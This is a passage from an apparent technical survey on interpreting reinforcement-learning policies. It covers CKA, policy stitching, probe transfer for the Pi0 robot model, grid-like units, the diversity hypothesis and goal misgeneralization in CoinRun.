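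Removal can also understate a unit's importance if the network has a backup. For example, a cart's policy might have two identical units that each add 4 to the score for moving right, while the score for moving left is zero. The probability of moving right is 0.9997. Without one of the units it is still 0.98, so an analyst who removes them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers it to 0.50. Researchers can catch this error by removing units in groups, but there are too many possible groups to test them all, so they need a hypothesis about which units belong together. Taufeeque and colleagues had one because their network has several channels for each direction. Where removal has no effect, as in half of a layer in the balancing task, the units may be useless or merely replaceable.

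A computation can also be spread over layers and time, so later processing can undo an edit made in one place, as when the Sokoban agent returned to a better plan. Häon and colleagues tested the effect of depth by activating units related to "up" in different parts of OpenVLA. The arm's average upward movement was 0.007 when they activated units only in early layers, 0.086 only in late layers, and 0.098 in all layers. The early layers may still matter, because later layers may have corrected the edit.

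Researchers can repeat an edit at every step and in every layer, but the more they repeat it, the closer they come to dictating the action. A more informative test is to edit one place briefly and see whether the change spreads as the hypothesis predicts. For example, if the Sokoban agent plans, blocking one square of a route should change the decoded plan at unedited squares. Bush and colleagues show several levels in which the whole decoded path moved to the long route after their edits, although they had put a direction at only one of that route's squares.

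## Comparing the latent spaces of separately trained policies

Most of the intervention studies examined a single network. With another seed, the Sokoban network might have stored its plan in other channels or learned a different way of planning. Four other Sokoban networks developed similar channels and kernels, but researchers could recognize the similarity only because they already knew what the channels did. For policies that nobody has analyzed, researchers need a general test of whether two hidden layers are the same despite arbitrary differences in the order and scale of their units.

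### What "the same" can mean

Suppose an analyst feeds the same observations to two policies and records a hidden layer of each. The two tables of activations have matching rows, but their columns belong to different units. The layers could be "the same" in several senses:

| Sense | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Same units | Reordering the columns of one table gives the other |
| Same up to rotation | A rotation or reflection, with one overall change of scale, turns one table into the other |
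| Same up to a linear map | An invertible matrix turns one table into the other |
| Same similarities | Inputs that are close together in one layer are close together in the other |
| Interchangeable | One policy's controller works with the other policy's encoder |

Individual units in separately trained networks rarely match. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2018 search for interchangeable groups of units in two networks, which found only very small groups in the intermediate layers.

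Allowing any linear map has the opposite problem. If a layer has 64 units and the analyst records only 50 inputs, some matrix can usually turn the table of activations into any other table with 50 rows, including one of random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score to all layers with at least as many units as recorded inputs, provided their rows are linearly independent. They therefore prefer a measure that stays the same only under rotations, reflections and overall scaling.

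### Centered kernel alignment

Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables, with each column's mean subtracted. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. To get the numerator, one can also take the inner product of every pair of rows in $X$, multiply it by the inner product of the same pair in $Y$, and add up the results. It is large when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both layers. CKA is 1 if the layers match up to rotation and scale, and 0 if no unit of one correlates with any unit of the other.

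Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time. Measures based on canonical correlation, an older method unaffected by most linear transformations of a layer's activations, were right between 1.4 and 15.1 percent of the time. On transformers, however, the older measures also did reasonably well.

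We illustrate what CKA measures by comparing the original cart with two others over the four recorded steps. One lacks the lamp unit, which its controller never used. The other has the lamp unit but lacks both units that respond to the walls.

| Second cart's layer | Second cart's behaviour | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| $(x_1, x_2, 0)$ | Identical to the original | 0.20 |
| $(0, 0, x_3)$ | Moves left or right at random | 0.99 |

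For the first row, the numerator is 15.75 and the denominator is 25.44 × 3.04. CKA gives more weight to principal directions with more variance, and the lamp accounts for most of the variance in the original layer. CKA therefore gives a low score to two carts that always act alike, and a nearly perfect score to a pair in which one cart can't steer.

Outliers can distort CKA for the same reason. If an analyst copies a recording of 1,000 steps and moves one activation vector in the copy very far from the others, CKA between the two recordings falls almost to zero. In a recording of a robot, such an outlier might come from the moment the robot fell over.

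The score also depends on how many inputs and units are recorded. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of units to inputs and can report similarity that isn't there. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA stabilized with 10,000 images, ten from each of 1,000 classes. The gripper recording had about 120 rows. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), CKA between a whole layer and a small sample of its own units was "completely misleading". This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but an analyst studying a policy can avoid it by recording every unit.

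*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that stretching a layer's distances without changing their order can change CKA but leaves the count of shared nearest neighbours the same. Two policies' layers might therefore have exactly the same situations closest together and still get a CKA well below 1.

Researchers have used CKA on agents despite these problems. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) compared the layers of a DQN with those of agents built on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, so for those comparisons the paper discusses how the score varies rather than its absolute value.

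### Describing inputs by their similarity to reference inputs

Stitching tests whether two layers are interchangeable by joining the encoder of one trained policy to the controller of another and running the combined agent. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) did this in *R3L* with CarRacing, a driving game seen from above in which they could change the grass colour, camera distance and driving task. Intact agents on green grass averaged 829. Stitched agents, whose encoder and controller came from policies trained on the same green grass with different seeds, averaged 175.

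The failure might mean that the encoders had extracted different information, or only that they expressed the same information in different coordinates. Relative representations remove some of the differences in coordinates. The analyst chooses reference inputs, called anchors, and replaces each activation vector $x$ with a list of its similarities to the anchors' activation vectors $a_1, \dots, a_d$:

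$$z = \big(\cos(x,a_1),\ \cos(x,a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(x,a_d)\big).$$

The cosine similarity $\cos(x,a)$ is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose one policy maps two anchors to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new observation to (3, 4). The observation's relative representation, which lists its cosine similarity to each anchor, is (0.6, 0.8). A second policy's latent space is the same but rotated by a quarter turn and doubled in size, so the anchors are at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the observation is at (−8, 6). The relative representation is unchanged, so a controller that takes it as input can work with either encoder.

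The method doesn't remove every arbitrary difference. If the first unit's activations are 10 times larger in a third policy, the observation moves to (30, 4) and its relative representation becomes (0.99, 0.13), even though this rescaling doesn't necessarily change the policy's actions.

Controllers have to learn from relative representations from the start, while the encoder is still changing and so changing the anchors' vectors. The researchers therefore averaged each anchor's vector over time to stabilize training. An encoder from one agent trained this way could then be combined with a controller from another. A green-grass encoder scored 781 with a green-grass controller from another seed and 787 with a red-grass controller. But on a task with a speed limit, agents trained this way scored only 624 even with their original parts, compared with 996 for agents trained without relative representations.

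The researchers also trained agents on grass of several colours, but agents stitched together from their parts still scored poorly, between −67 and 13. An encoder can evidently learn to tolerate different scenery without learning the same coordinates as another encoder.

### Aligning ordinary policies with SAPS

Semantic Alignment for Policy Stitching (SAPS), which Ricciardi and colleagues proposed in 2025, works on ordinary policies that are already trained. It translates one encoder's activation vectors into another's latent space with a map $\tau(x) = Rx + b$. The researchers use a singular value decomposition to estimate the matrix $R$ and the vector $b$ from pairs of matched observations, so that each translated vector is close to its counterpart. The stitched policy, $\psi_2(\tau(\phi_1(o)))$, combines the first policy's encoder $\phi_1$ with the second policy's controller $\psi_2$.

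A matched pair shows the same situation in two versions of the environment, such as the same bend with green grass and with red. If the researchers knew exactly how the images differed, they made the pairs by recolouring the pixels. Otherwise, they recorded an agent's actions in one environment and replayed them in the other, starting from the same random seed. Replaying requires an environment with no further randomness, or the two cars would soon be in different places. Both methods rely on the agent's own episodes to cover most of the situations that the stitched agent will meet.

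The table gives average scores. The intact agents had the same scenery and task as the stitched ones, and their CarRacing scores come from the earlier R3L study.

| Game | Encoder | Controller | Joined directly | Joined with SAPS | Intact agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | Green grass | Green grass, other seed | 175 | 822 | 829 |
| CarRacing | Green grass | Red grass | 167 | 786 | 829 |
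| CarRacing | Distant camera | Green grass | 152 | 714 | 872 |
| CarRacing | Green grass | Speed limit | 148 | 764 | 996 |
| LunarLander | White background | White background, other seed | −413 | 19 | 221 |

In CarRacing, most of the incompatibility between seeds was a difference in coordinates that a linear map and a shift could remove. A controller that had learned to drive slowly could use an encoder trained for ordinary driving, so the encoders must have kept more information than the next action, at least in the speed-limit case. That combination was less reliable, with a standard deviation of 287.

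A stitched policy can score well even if the two latent spaces don't match as a whole, because the map only has to be accurate in the directions that the controller uses. It might also score well even if training didn't make the encoders alike, because a linear map might extract enough information from an untrained encoder for the controller to drive. Researchers could test this by stitching untrained encoders to trained controllers.

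### Similar activations, failed landings

In LunarLander, the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform. SAPS improved on joining the parts directly, but the stitched agents still scored far below intact ones. When the controller came from an agent trained under weaker gravity (−3 instead of −10), the average score with SAPS was −242, hardly better than the −276 without alignment.

Ricciardi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the activation vectors of matched frames. It averaged between 0.23 and 0.30 without alignment and between 0.92 and 0.99 after alignment. The aligned values were high in both games, although only the cars could perform their task, so they did not predict the failure in the other game.

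Landing may be sensitive to small mismatches between the translated and correct vectors. Suppose one unit has a value near 10 in every state, and the sign of another unit decides which side thruster fires. If the correct vector is (10, 0.5) and the translated one is (10, −0.5), their cosine similarity is 0.995, but the wrong thruster fires. Most of the similarity comes from the first unit, which doesn't affect this decision. That unit could also give two unrelated frames a high score, so a high score for matched frames means little unless mismatched frames score clearly lower.

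An average over frames also gives no extra weight to the moments that decide an episode, such as the last second before touchdown. Mistakes may also compound, because each wrong action takes the spacecraft further from the states used to fit the map. A spacecraft that tilts close to the ground may have no time to recover, whereas a car that drifts toward the grass can steer back. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a test could measure how often the translated vectors change the controller's action and whether those errors cluster near the ground.

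Studies of other networks have found the same gap between measured similarity and function. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) trained networks on new classes of objects and compared their layers before and after. In the later layers, CKA indicated only minor changes, but stitching showed that those changes had severely affected what the network could do. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models to have low CKA with one another, and they reached low scores while their outputs stayed very similar. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so it's unclear how much similarity a score of 0.8 represents.

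A similarity score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether two policies function the same way. Successful stitching is better evidence, but a failure is harder to interpret because the encoder may lack the needed information, the relationship between the two spaces may be nonlinear, or the matched observations may have missed important states.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

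Policies from different seeds may also behave differently, which complicates any comparison of their hidden layers. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms and ten seeds each, then had every agent play 100 games. With one algorithm, individual Q\*bert agents tended to score either high or low, and the average score of 2,425 was among the rarest. In Space Invaders, the scores formed two groups only when the researchers pooled the seeds. The study measured only scores, although later work cites it as evidence that agents with similar scores behave differently. Its results are a reason not to rely on an average score to describe an agent.

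*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) measured behaviour directly by comparing the action probabilities that different training runs gave in the same states. It used ten seeds on each of 18 simulated control tasks. The runs achieved high rewards but differed greatly in their actions. When three runs of a simulated cheetah started from the same position, one began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump.

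Small differences in estimated value can produce large differences in action. Many algorithms choose action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how random the choice is. Suppose one run estimates the values of hopping and walking at 10.0 and 9.8, and another run estimates them at 9.8 and 10.0. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the first run hops with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.02. With $\alpha = 1$, these probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45.

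Hussing and colleagues prove that if the temperature $\alpha$ is at least the largest difference between the two runs' value estimates divided by a constant $\kappa$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) is at most $2\kappa$. One run's estimates aren't available to the other, so their method, QED, uses the disagreement between two critics within the same run instead. It raises the temperature where the critics disagree and lowers it as they converge. This cut the divergence between runs by about a factor of 100 with little loss of reward, although the strictest settings reduced reward by between 5 and more than 10 percent, depending on the base algorithm. With QED, all three cheetahs started with a wide jump.

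The study did not compare hidden layers, and policies that act alike can still differ internally. But its agents would be useful for such a comparison. An ordinary hopping cheetah and a walking one visit different states, so their encoders learn from different data, and any shared set of observations will include some unfamiliar to one of them. With agents that behave alike, differences between the layers would be easier to attribute to how each network represents its observations.

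### Recurrent networks with different geometry and shared dynamics

All the comparisons so far treat a layer as a cloud of points. But a recurrent network's hidden state changes over time, and two networks might share the pattern of change even if their clouds have different shapes. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested this by training 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used four architectures, two activation functions, and various sizes and weight penalties, with 30 seeds per configuration. The networks learned neuroscience tasks from correct answers, so they were not reinforcement-learning policies.

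To compare how hidden states move, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are hidden states that don't change while the input is constant. For a network that updates its state by $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, a fixed point satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$. For example, a single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ climbs to about 0.96 and stays there if it starts at 0.1, and falls to about −0.96 if it starts at −0.1. The unit can therefore store one bit. An unstable fixed point at zero separates the two stable ones. Another network could have its three fixed points elsewhere in a larger latent space and still store the bit in the same way.

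One task was to remember three such bits. The networks stored the eight possible combinations at eight stable fixed points, and unstable fixed points between them directed the state from one memory to another. The researchers drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with arrows for the transitions. These graphs were very similar across architectures, but the geometry of the activations differed systematically by architecture and activation function. The researchers measured geometry mainly with a version of canonical correlation analysis, and CKA gave similar groupings.

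In another task, networks added up one of two noisy inputs and ignored the other. By the geometric measure, trained ReLU networks were more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A similarity score can evidently reflect a network's components more than what it has learned, so a comparison of two policy architectures should include untrained versions of both.

The dynamics did not match completely across networks. On the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points varied with the activation function, and some architectures spread the sum over more directions than others. On the memory task, the researchers discarded the fewer than 10 percent of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, which removed some possible differences from the comparison.

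Later studies found less agreement on other tasks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes tasks on which networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions, although these fell into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal mechanisms for one task across training runs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) attributes much of the agreement elsewhere to a bias in training toward simple solutions. If so, shared dynamics may reflect that bias, and other solutions may work just as well.

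### The dispute over grid-like units

Researchers have argued about this issue most over grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire whenever the animal is at any point of a regular triangular lattice covering the ground. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to track position in a square arena from speed and rotation, a task called path integration. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units developed grid-like activity. When they retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23 percent of the units were grid-like. They concluded that such units emerge in a generic network trained for path integration, though none appeared without regularization such as dropout, which silences random units during training.

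In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, settings and seeds. Most learned to track their position, but few developed even one grid-like unit.

The network's output format mattered most. Networks trained to output plain coordinates did not develop grids. Networks trained to reproduce a simple bump of activity around each of many locations did so only when the researchers added further constraints. Grids appeared mainly when each bump was surrounded by a ring of inhibition with a particular shape, and the width of the bump determined the spacing of the grid. For a related family of shapes, only one of 1,086 runs gave clearly better grids than the usual successful setup, and two runs that differed from that run only in their random seed did not.

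These proportions depend on which settings the researchers tried, so they aren't the probability that path integration produces grids in general. But the search concentrated on settings known to produce grids, which should have favoured the original claim. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already found that the grid pattern depends on the training settings. In networks like Banino's, a low learning rate with strict limits on the size of updates gave hexagonal grids, and a higher learning rate gave square ones.

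In a follow-up, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintain that path integrators almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by other means. The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) is more favourable to a connection, describing several models in which path integration leads to hexagonal grids when the code for position must also be efficient or preserve distances. In these models, the efficiency requirement alone can produce hexagons, and path integration makes their axes line up. None of the models has been reported to use the mechanism that standard brain models use to update the grid as the animal moves.

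Banino's 100 retrainings and Schaeffer's failures are compatible. Retraining with new seeds shows that a result is stable for one setup, but all 100 networks used the same targets and dropout, either of which could have produced the grids. To attribute a representation to the task, researchers must also vary the rest of the setup.

Banino and colleagues also tested whether an agent uses its grid-like units. They built their network into a larger agent, which learned to find hidden goals by reinforcement learning. The agent stored the grid network's activations whenever it reached the goal and used them to find its way back. When the researchers replaced these with the activations for another location, the agent went straight there and circled the spot. Silencing the most grid-like units in the stored activations also hurt its performance more than silencing other units. This agent therefore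 used its grid-like units to navigate, even if most networks that can track their position never develop any.

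## The same policy in changed environments

To test whether an interpretation made in one environment still holds in another, researchers can keep the network fixed and change its surroundings, rather than retraining it on the same task with a new seed. The cart's probe for distance failed this test when the corridor was lengthened from 4 metres to 10.

### Lost, encoded differently or used differently

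When a policy enters a new environment, its hidden layer may no longer encode a quantity that an analyst previously found there. The layer may also encode the quantity differently, so that the old probe decodes it incorrectly. Or the encoding may stay the same while its effect on the action changes.

When the cart runs in the 10-metre corridor, the old probe $2-\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-x_2)$ gives a distance to the left wall that is 3 metres too low at every position. A new probe fitted there, $5-\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-x_2)$, is exact, so the layer still contains the distance in a different form. But if the recordings mix both corridors, the vector (2, 0, 5) can occur 1 metre from the left wall in the narrow corridor or 4 metres from it in the wide one. No probe can then recover the distance from the layer, although the observation still contains it.

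A probe for the cart's offset from the middle works in both corridors without refitting, but the offset's effect on the action differs between them. When the cart is 1 metre from the left wall, lowering unit 1 by 2 cuts the probability of moving right from 0.88 to 0.50 in the narrow corridor, but only from 0.9997 to 0.998 in the wide one.

| What happened to the quantity | Old probe, unchanged | New probe, fitted in the new setting | What an intervention can add |
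|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | The same edit has the same effect as before |
| Lost | Fails | Fails | Writing the correct value into the layer may restore the behaviour |
| Encoded differently | Fails | Works | Translating the activations into the old form may restore the behaviour |
| Encoded as before, used differently | Works | Works | The same edit has a different effect |

The maze policy is an example of the last row. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, and it took the cheese in about 71 percent of them. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice with 82 percent accuracy. They also replaced the activations of the policy's eleven cheese-tracking channels with activations from another maze. This changed the most likely action in 40 percent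 of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. But when the replacement activations put the cheese far from the corner, the mouse could ignore it, as it sometimes ignored real cheese, so the policy evidently can represent the cheese without heading for it.

A policy can also be right to change how it uses information. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. If the wind gauge jams at "no wind" and the agent learns of this, it should stop relying on the reading, even though the reading is still in its input.

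When the old and new probes both do badly, the new observations may contain less information about the quantity being probed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports this problem in a prediction model, where two probes with an $R^2$ of 0.64 fell to 0.40 and 0.34 on unfamiliar data. ($R^2$ is the usual score for predicting a number, and 1 is perfect.) The model's own error rose from within 3 percent of the theoretical minimum to more than twice the minimum. That minimum already accounts for harder data, so the model had become worse at its task, but the raw probe scores could not show whether its representation had degraded too. The paper therefore proposes normalizing the scores. For a policy, an analyst can estimate the best score any method could get when recovering the quantity from the new observations, and compare the probe's score with that estimate.

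### Pi0 in altered kitchens

In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) ran the two probe tests on Pi0, a VLA. Pi0 joins a pretrained image-and-language model to an "action expert", a module that turns random noise into a series of movements in ten steps. They trained Pi0 on the four LIBERO suites, each a sequence of ten simulated tasks, and saved a copy of the network after every task. To prevent forgetting, they stored 1,000 frames from each task and drew half of every later training batch from them.

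They then tested the saved networks on the original tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the same tasks in seven ways: different background textures, lighting, camera position, object layout, robot starting position or instruction wording, or added sensor noise. The last two columns of the table give the average fall in a task's success rate as training went on to other tasks.

| Suite | Success just after learning, original (%) | Success just after learning, altered (%) | Later loss, original (points) | Later loss, altered (points) |
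|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79 | 52 | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | 91 | 64 | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | 72 | 47 | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 56 | 18 | −3.6 | 16 |

In the original scenes, Pi0 forgot almost nothing and improved slightly on three suites. In the altered scenes, it often stopped succeeding at a task after learning only one or two more. LIBERO-10 shows the smallest loss because its success rate was low to begin with. The stored frames all came from the original scenes, so they gave Pi0 no practice with the alterations.

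At first, some alterations lowered success much more than others. New lighting made little difference in three of the suites, whereas a new starting position for the robot cut success from 79 to 26 percent in Spatial and from 91 to 21 percent in Object. In these two suites, the few tasks on which Pi0 still had some success were largely the same for every kind of alteration. The average correlation between task success under different kinds of alteration was 0.73 in Spatial and 0.82 in Object, and adjusting for success in the original scenes barely changed it. Ruiz and colleagues think this suggests a common cause inside the network, since a separate weakness for camera angles, for example, should have produced its own pattern across tasks.

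A CKA comparison of each task's activations just after learning with those at the end of training showed where the network had changed. In the vision encoder, activations for altered scenes drifted by at most 0.02 more than those for original scenes. The combined image-and-language features showed a small but consistent extra drift. The action expert drifted most, though its results varied widely, especially on the two harder suites. These measurements have two weaknesses. The recorded episodes came from the final network for original scenes but from earlier networks for altered ones, and the action features came from the first of the ten steps, when they still contained a lot of noise.

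### What the three probe tests found

For each saved network and each task it had learned, Ruiz and colleagues fitted linear probes for the positions of the gripper and the object it had to move. The gripper's position is the easier target because Pi0 receives readings of the robot's own posture, whereas the object's position has to come from the images.

They tested each probe on held-out episodes in the original scenes, then moved it unchanged to the altered scenes. They also fitted and tested a new probe there. The moved probe's score was the lowest of the three in 96.6 percent of cases for the gripper and 92.9 percent for the object. For the object, its median $R^2$ was about −1.32 on the image-and-language features and −3.33 on the action expert's features.

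A negative $R^2$ is possible because the score compares the probe with a constant guess:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average true value in the test data. Always predicting $\bar{y}$ gives a score of 0. A score of −1.32 means that the probe's squared error was 2.32 times that baseline's, and −3.33 means it was 4.33 times.

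A probe can have a large negative score even when its predictions track the truth. In the wide corridor, the cart's old probe is wrong by exactly 3 metres everywhere, and adding 3 would correct it. If the test positions are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 metres from the wall, its $R^2$ is about −0.13. If they are 4, 5 and 6 metres, the same error gives −12.5, because the positions vary less. A similar effect could have lowered Pi0's scores. When a robot fails before it lifts anything, the object hardly moves, so even a modest error is large compared with the variation in the object's position. Reporting the error in centimetres and the correlation with the true position would help to distinguish a constant offset or low variation from predictions that are unrelated to the truth.

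The choice of probe may also have contributed. Ruiz and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which has no penalty on large weights. Such probes can fit the original scenes well but give very inaccurate predictions for activation vectors slightly outside the range they were fitted on. A penalized probe might have lost less accuracy in the changed environments.

Refitting the probes recovered most of the lost performance in most cases, although the new probes generally still did worse than those in the original scenes. A linear probe could therefore often still read the object's position, which fits the "encoded differently" row of the table. The gripper result is weaker evidence of what Pi0 had learned, because a probe can extract much of the robot's posture even from a network with random weights, as Ahmed and colleagues found for π0.5.

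It is less clear that the change in encoding caused the robot to fail. In a suite of ten tasks, 10 of the 55 combinations of saved network and learned task (18 percent) involve a task that Pi0 has only just learned. In only 3.4 percent of gripper cases was the moved probe not the worst, so it must have transferred badly in many of the newly learned cases, where Pi0 still succeeded in a good share of altered scenes. The later layers of a network are nonlinear and had much more training than the probe, so they may still work under a shift that makes the probe fail.

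Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and covers one model, one training method and one seed. Researchers could test their explanation with an intervention that fits a linear map from activations in altered scenes to those in matching original scenes, as SAPS does between networks, and passes the mapped activations to the rest of Pi0. If the encoding is the problem, the robot should start to succeed again.

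### Probes that moved with little loss

Language models show the same pattern as Pi0 in some settings. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) used linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Probes trained on one kind of task did much worse on another, especially for long answers. Probes fitted separately to each dataset still worked, so the activations still contained the information but represented it differently.

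Other probes transfer well. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on Llama-3.3-70B to list uses for everyday objects, and trained probes to classify the activations as high or low in creativity. They trained a probe on three objects, such as a brick, a stapler and a paperclip, and tested it on a fourth, such as a bowl. Accuracy was only about 5 to 6 percentage points lower than for probes trained and tested on the same object.

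This loss can't be compared directly with Pi0's. A classifier only has to put each case on the correct side of a boundary, so a constant error that greatly lowers $R^2$ may barely change its accuracy. The environments also changed by different amounts. Bowls were absent from the probe's training but surely not from Llama's, whereas the altered scenes were absent from both the probe's training and Pi0's task training. Finally, machine-generated labels defined creativity for all the objects, so a probe could transfer by detecting whatever tends to be labeled creative, regardless of the object.

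Bhardwaj and colleagues found that progress probes transferred well between tasks in a robot policy. Using six tasks on real hardware, they fitted the probes on three and tested them on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. The average AUROC on the unseen tasks was 0.81, higher than for the other monitors they retrained in the same way. Here, too, the policy may already have been trained on the tasks that were new to the probes. Progress may also transfer more easily than an object's coordinates, because a monitor only has to rank states, and a constant error doesn't change their ranking.

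A probe can lose some accuracy and still be useful. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a frozen probe to detect when a language model confuses which fact belongs to which entity. In all six models tested, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. When two of these changed at once, it remained better in five of the six. This can be enough for a warning, but it doesn't show that the probe's direction has kept exactly the same meaning.

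### The diversity hypothesis

Whether an interpretation carries over may depend on how varied the training was. Jacob Hilton and colleagues proposed a related idea, the diversity hypothesis, in 2020 after studying an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. They suggested that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. The levels could be patches of colour, whole objects or the strategy of the game.

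The proposed reason is that a network trained with little variety can memorize. If it sees the same 100 game levels repeatedly, a particular background hill may predict the coin as well as any other feature does. The hill is useless in new levels, where only features that track the relevant objects keep working. Variety is not enough by itself, because the objects must also matter for the task.

CoinRun generates each level's layout at random but draws on a small, fixed set of images. Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features in the third of five convolutional layers, corresponding to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorized colour patterns, and later ones contained mixtures that were hard to interpret. This matches the hypothesis, because the game rearranges objects between levels.

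To test the idea, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. For every agent, they split the third layer's activations into eight features and displayed where each feature was active and how it affected the value estimate. Two researchers, who weren't told the number of levels, then judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. The table shows their judgments averaged across agents and researchers.

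| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Range across agents and raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 | 70–96 |

All the agents completed more than 99 percent of their training levels, so these differences were not visible in their training scores. When an agent was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorized how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

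The ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53 percent of features interpretable and the other 9 percent. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on from the smoothness of its value estimate, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. They also tried adding variety by generating the game's images at random, but this did not make their method for visualizing features work better. They suspected that agents could still solve the game with simple visual shortcuts.

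Two other studies support the argument about memorizing. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, found that in some games agents need as many as 10,000 training levels before they do as well on new levels as on old ones. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) tested for memorizing by training a linear classifier to identify the current level from the agent's activations. With 200 training levels, the classifier was right 49 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing. Two methods that choose training levels adaptively lowered its accuracy to 34 and 23 percent, and methods with lower classifier accuracy also had a smaller performance gap between training and new levels. Neither study asked people to interpret features, so the evidence linking variety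 in training levels to interpretability still comes mainly from the 2020 ratings.

### Coin, wall or right-hand side

Even 100,000 different levels may not be enough to determine what a feature represents. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that still avoid hazards but generally run past the coin when it is elsewhere. They also tested one of Hilton's published agents with the coin moved, and it behaved the same way, although analysis of that agent had found a feature that seemed to detect coins.

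This is goal misgeneralization, which differs from simply failing in a new environment. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by testing whether a model of an agent pursuing some goal explains the agent's path better than a model of an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability above 0.99 that a policy that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. The method requires a list of possible goals and becomes impractical in large environments.

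The agent sometimes gets a moved coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 percent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without this baseline, the agent's 59 percent success rate might look like partial understanding of coins.

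An activation that rises as the agent nears the end of an ordinary level could represent the coin, the wall or the distance travelled to the right. Probes cannot separate these quantities in ordinary levels because they are correlated there. Interventions cannot separate them there either, because an edit that makes the agent stop seeking the coin also makes it stop seeking the wall.

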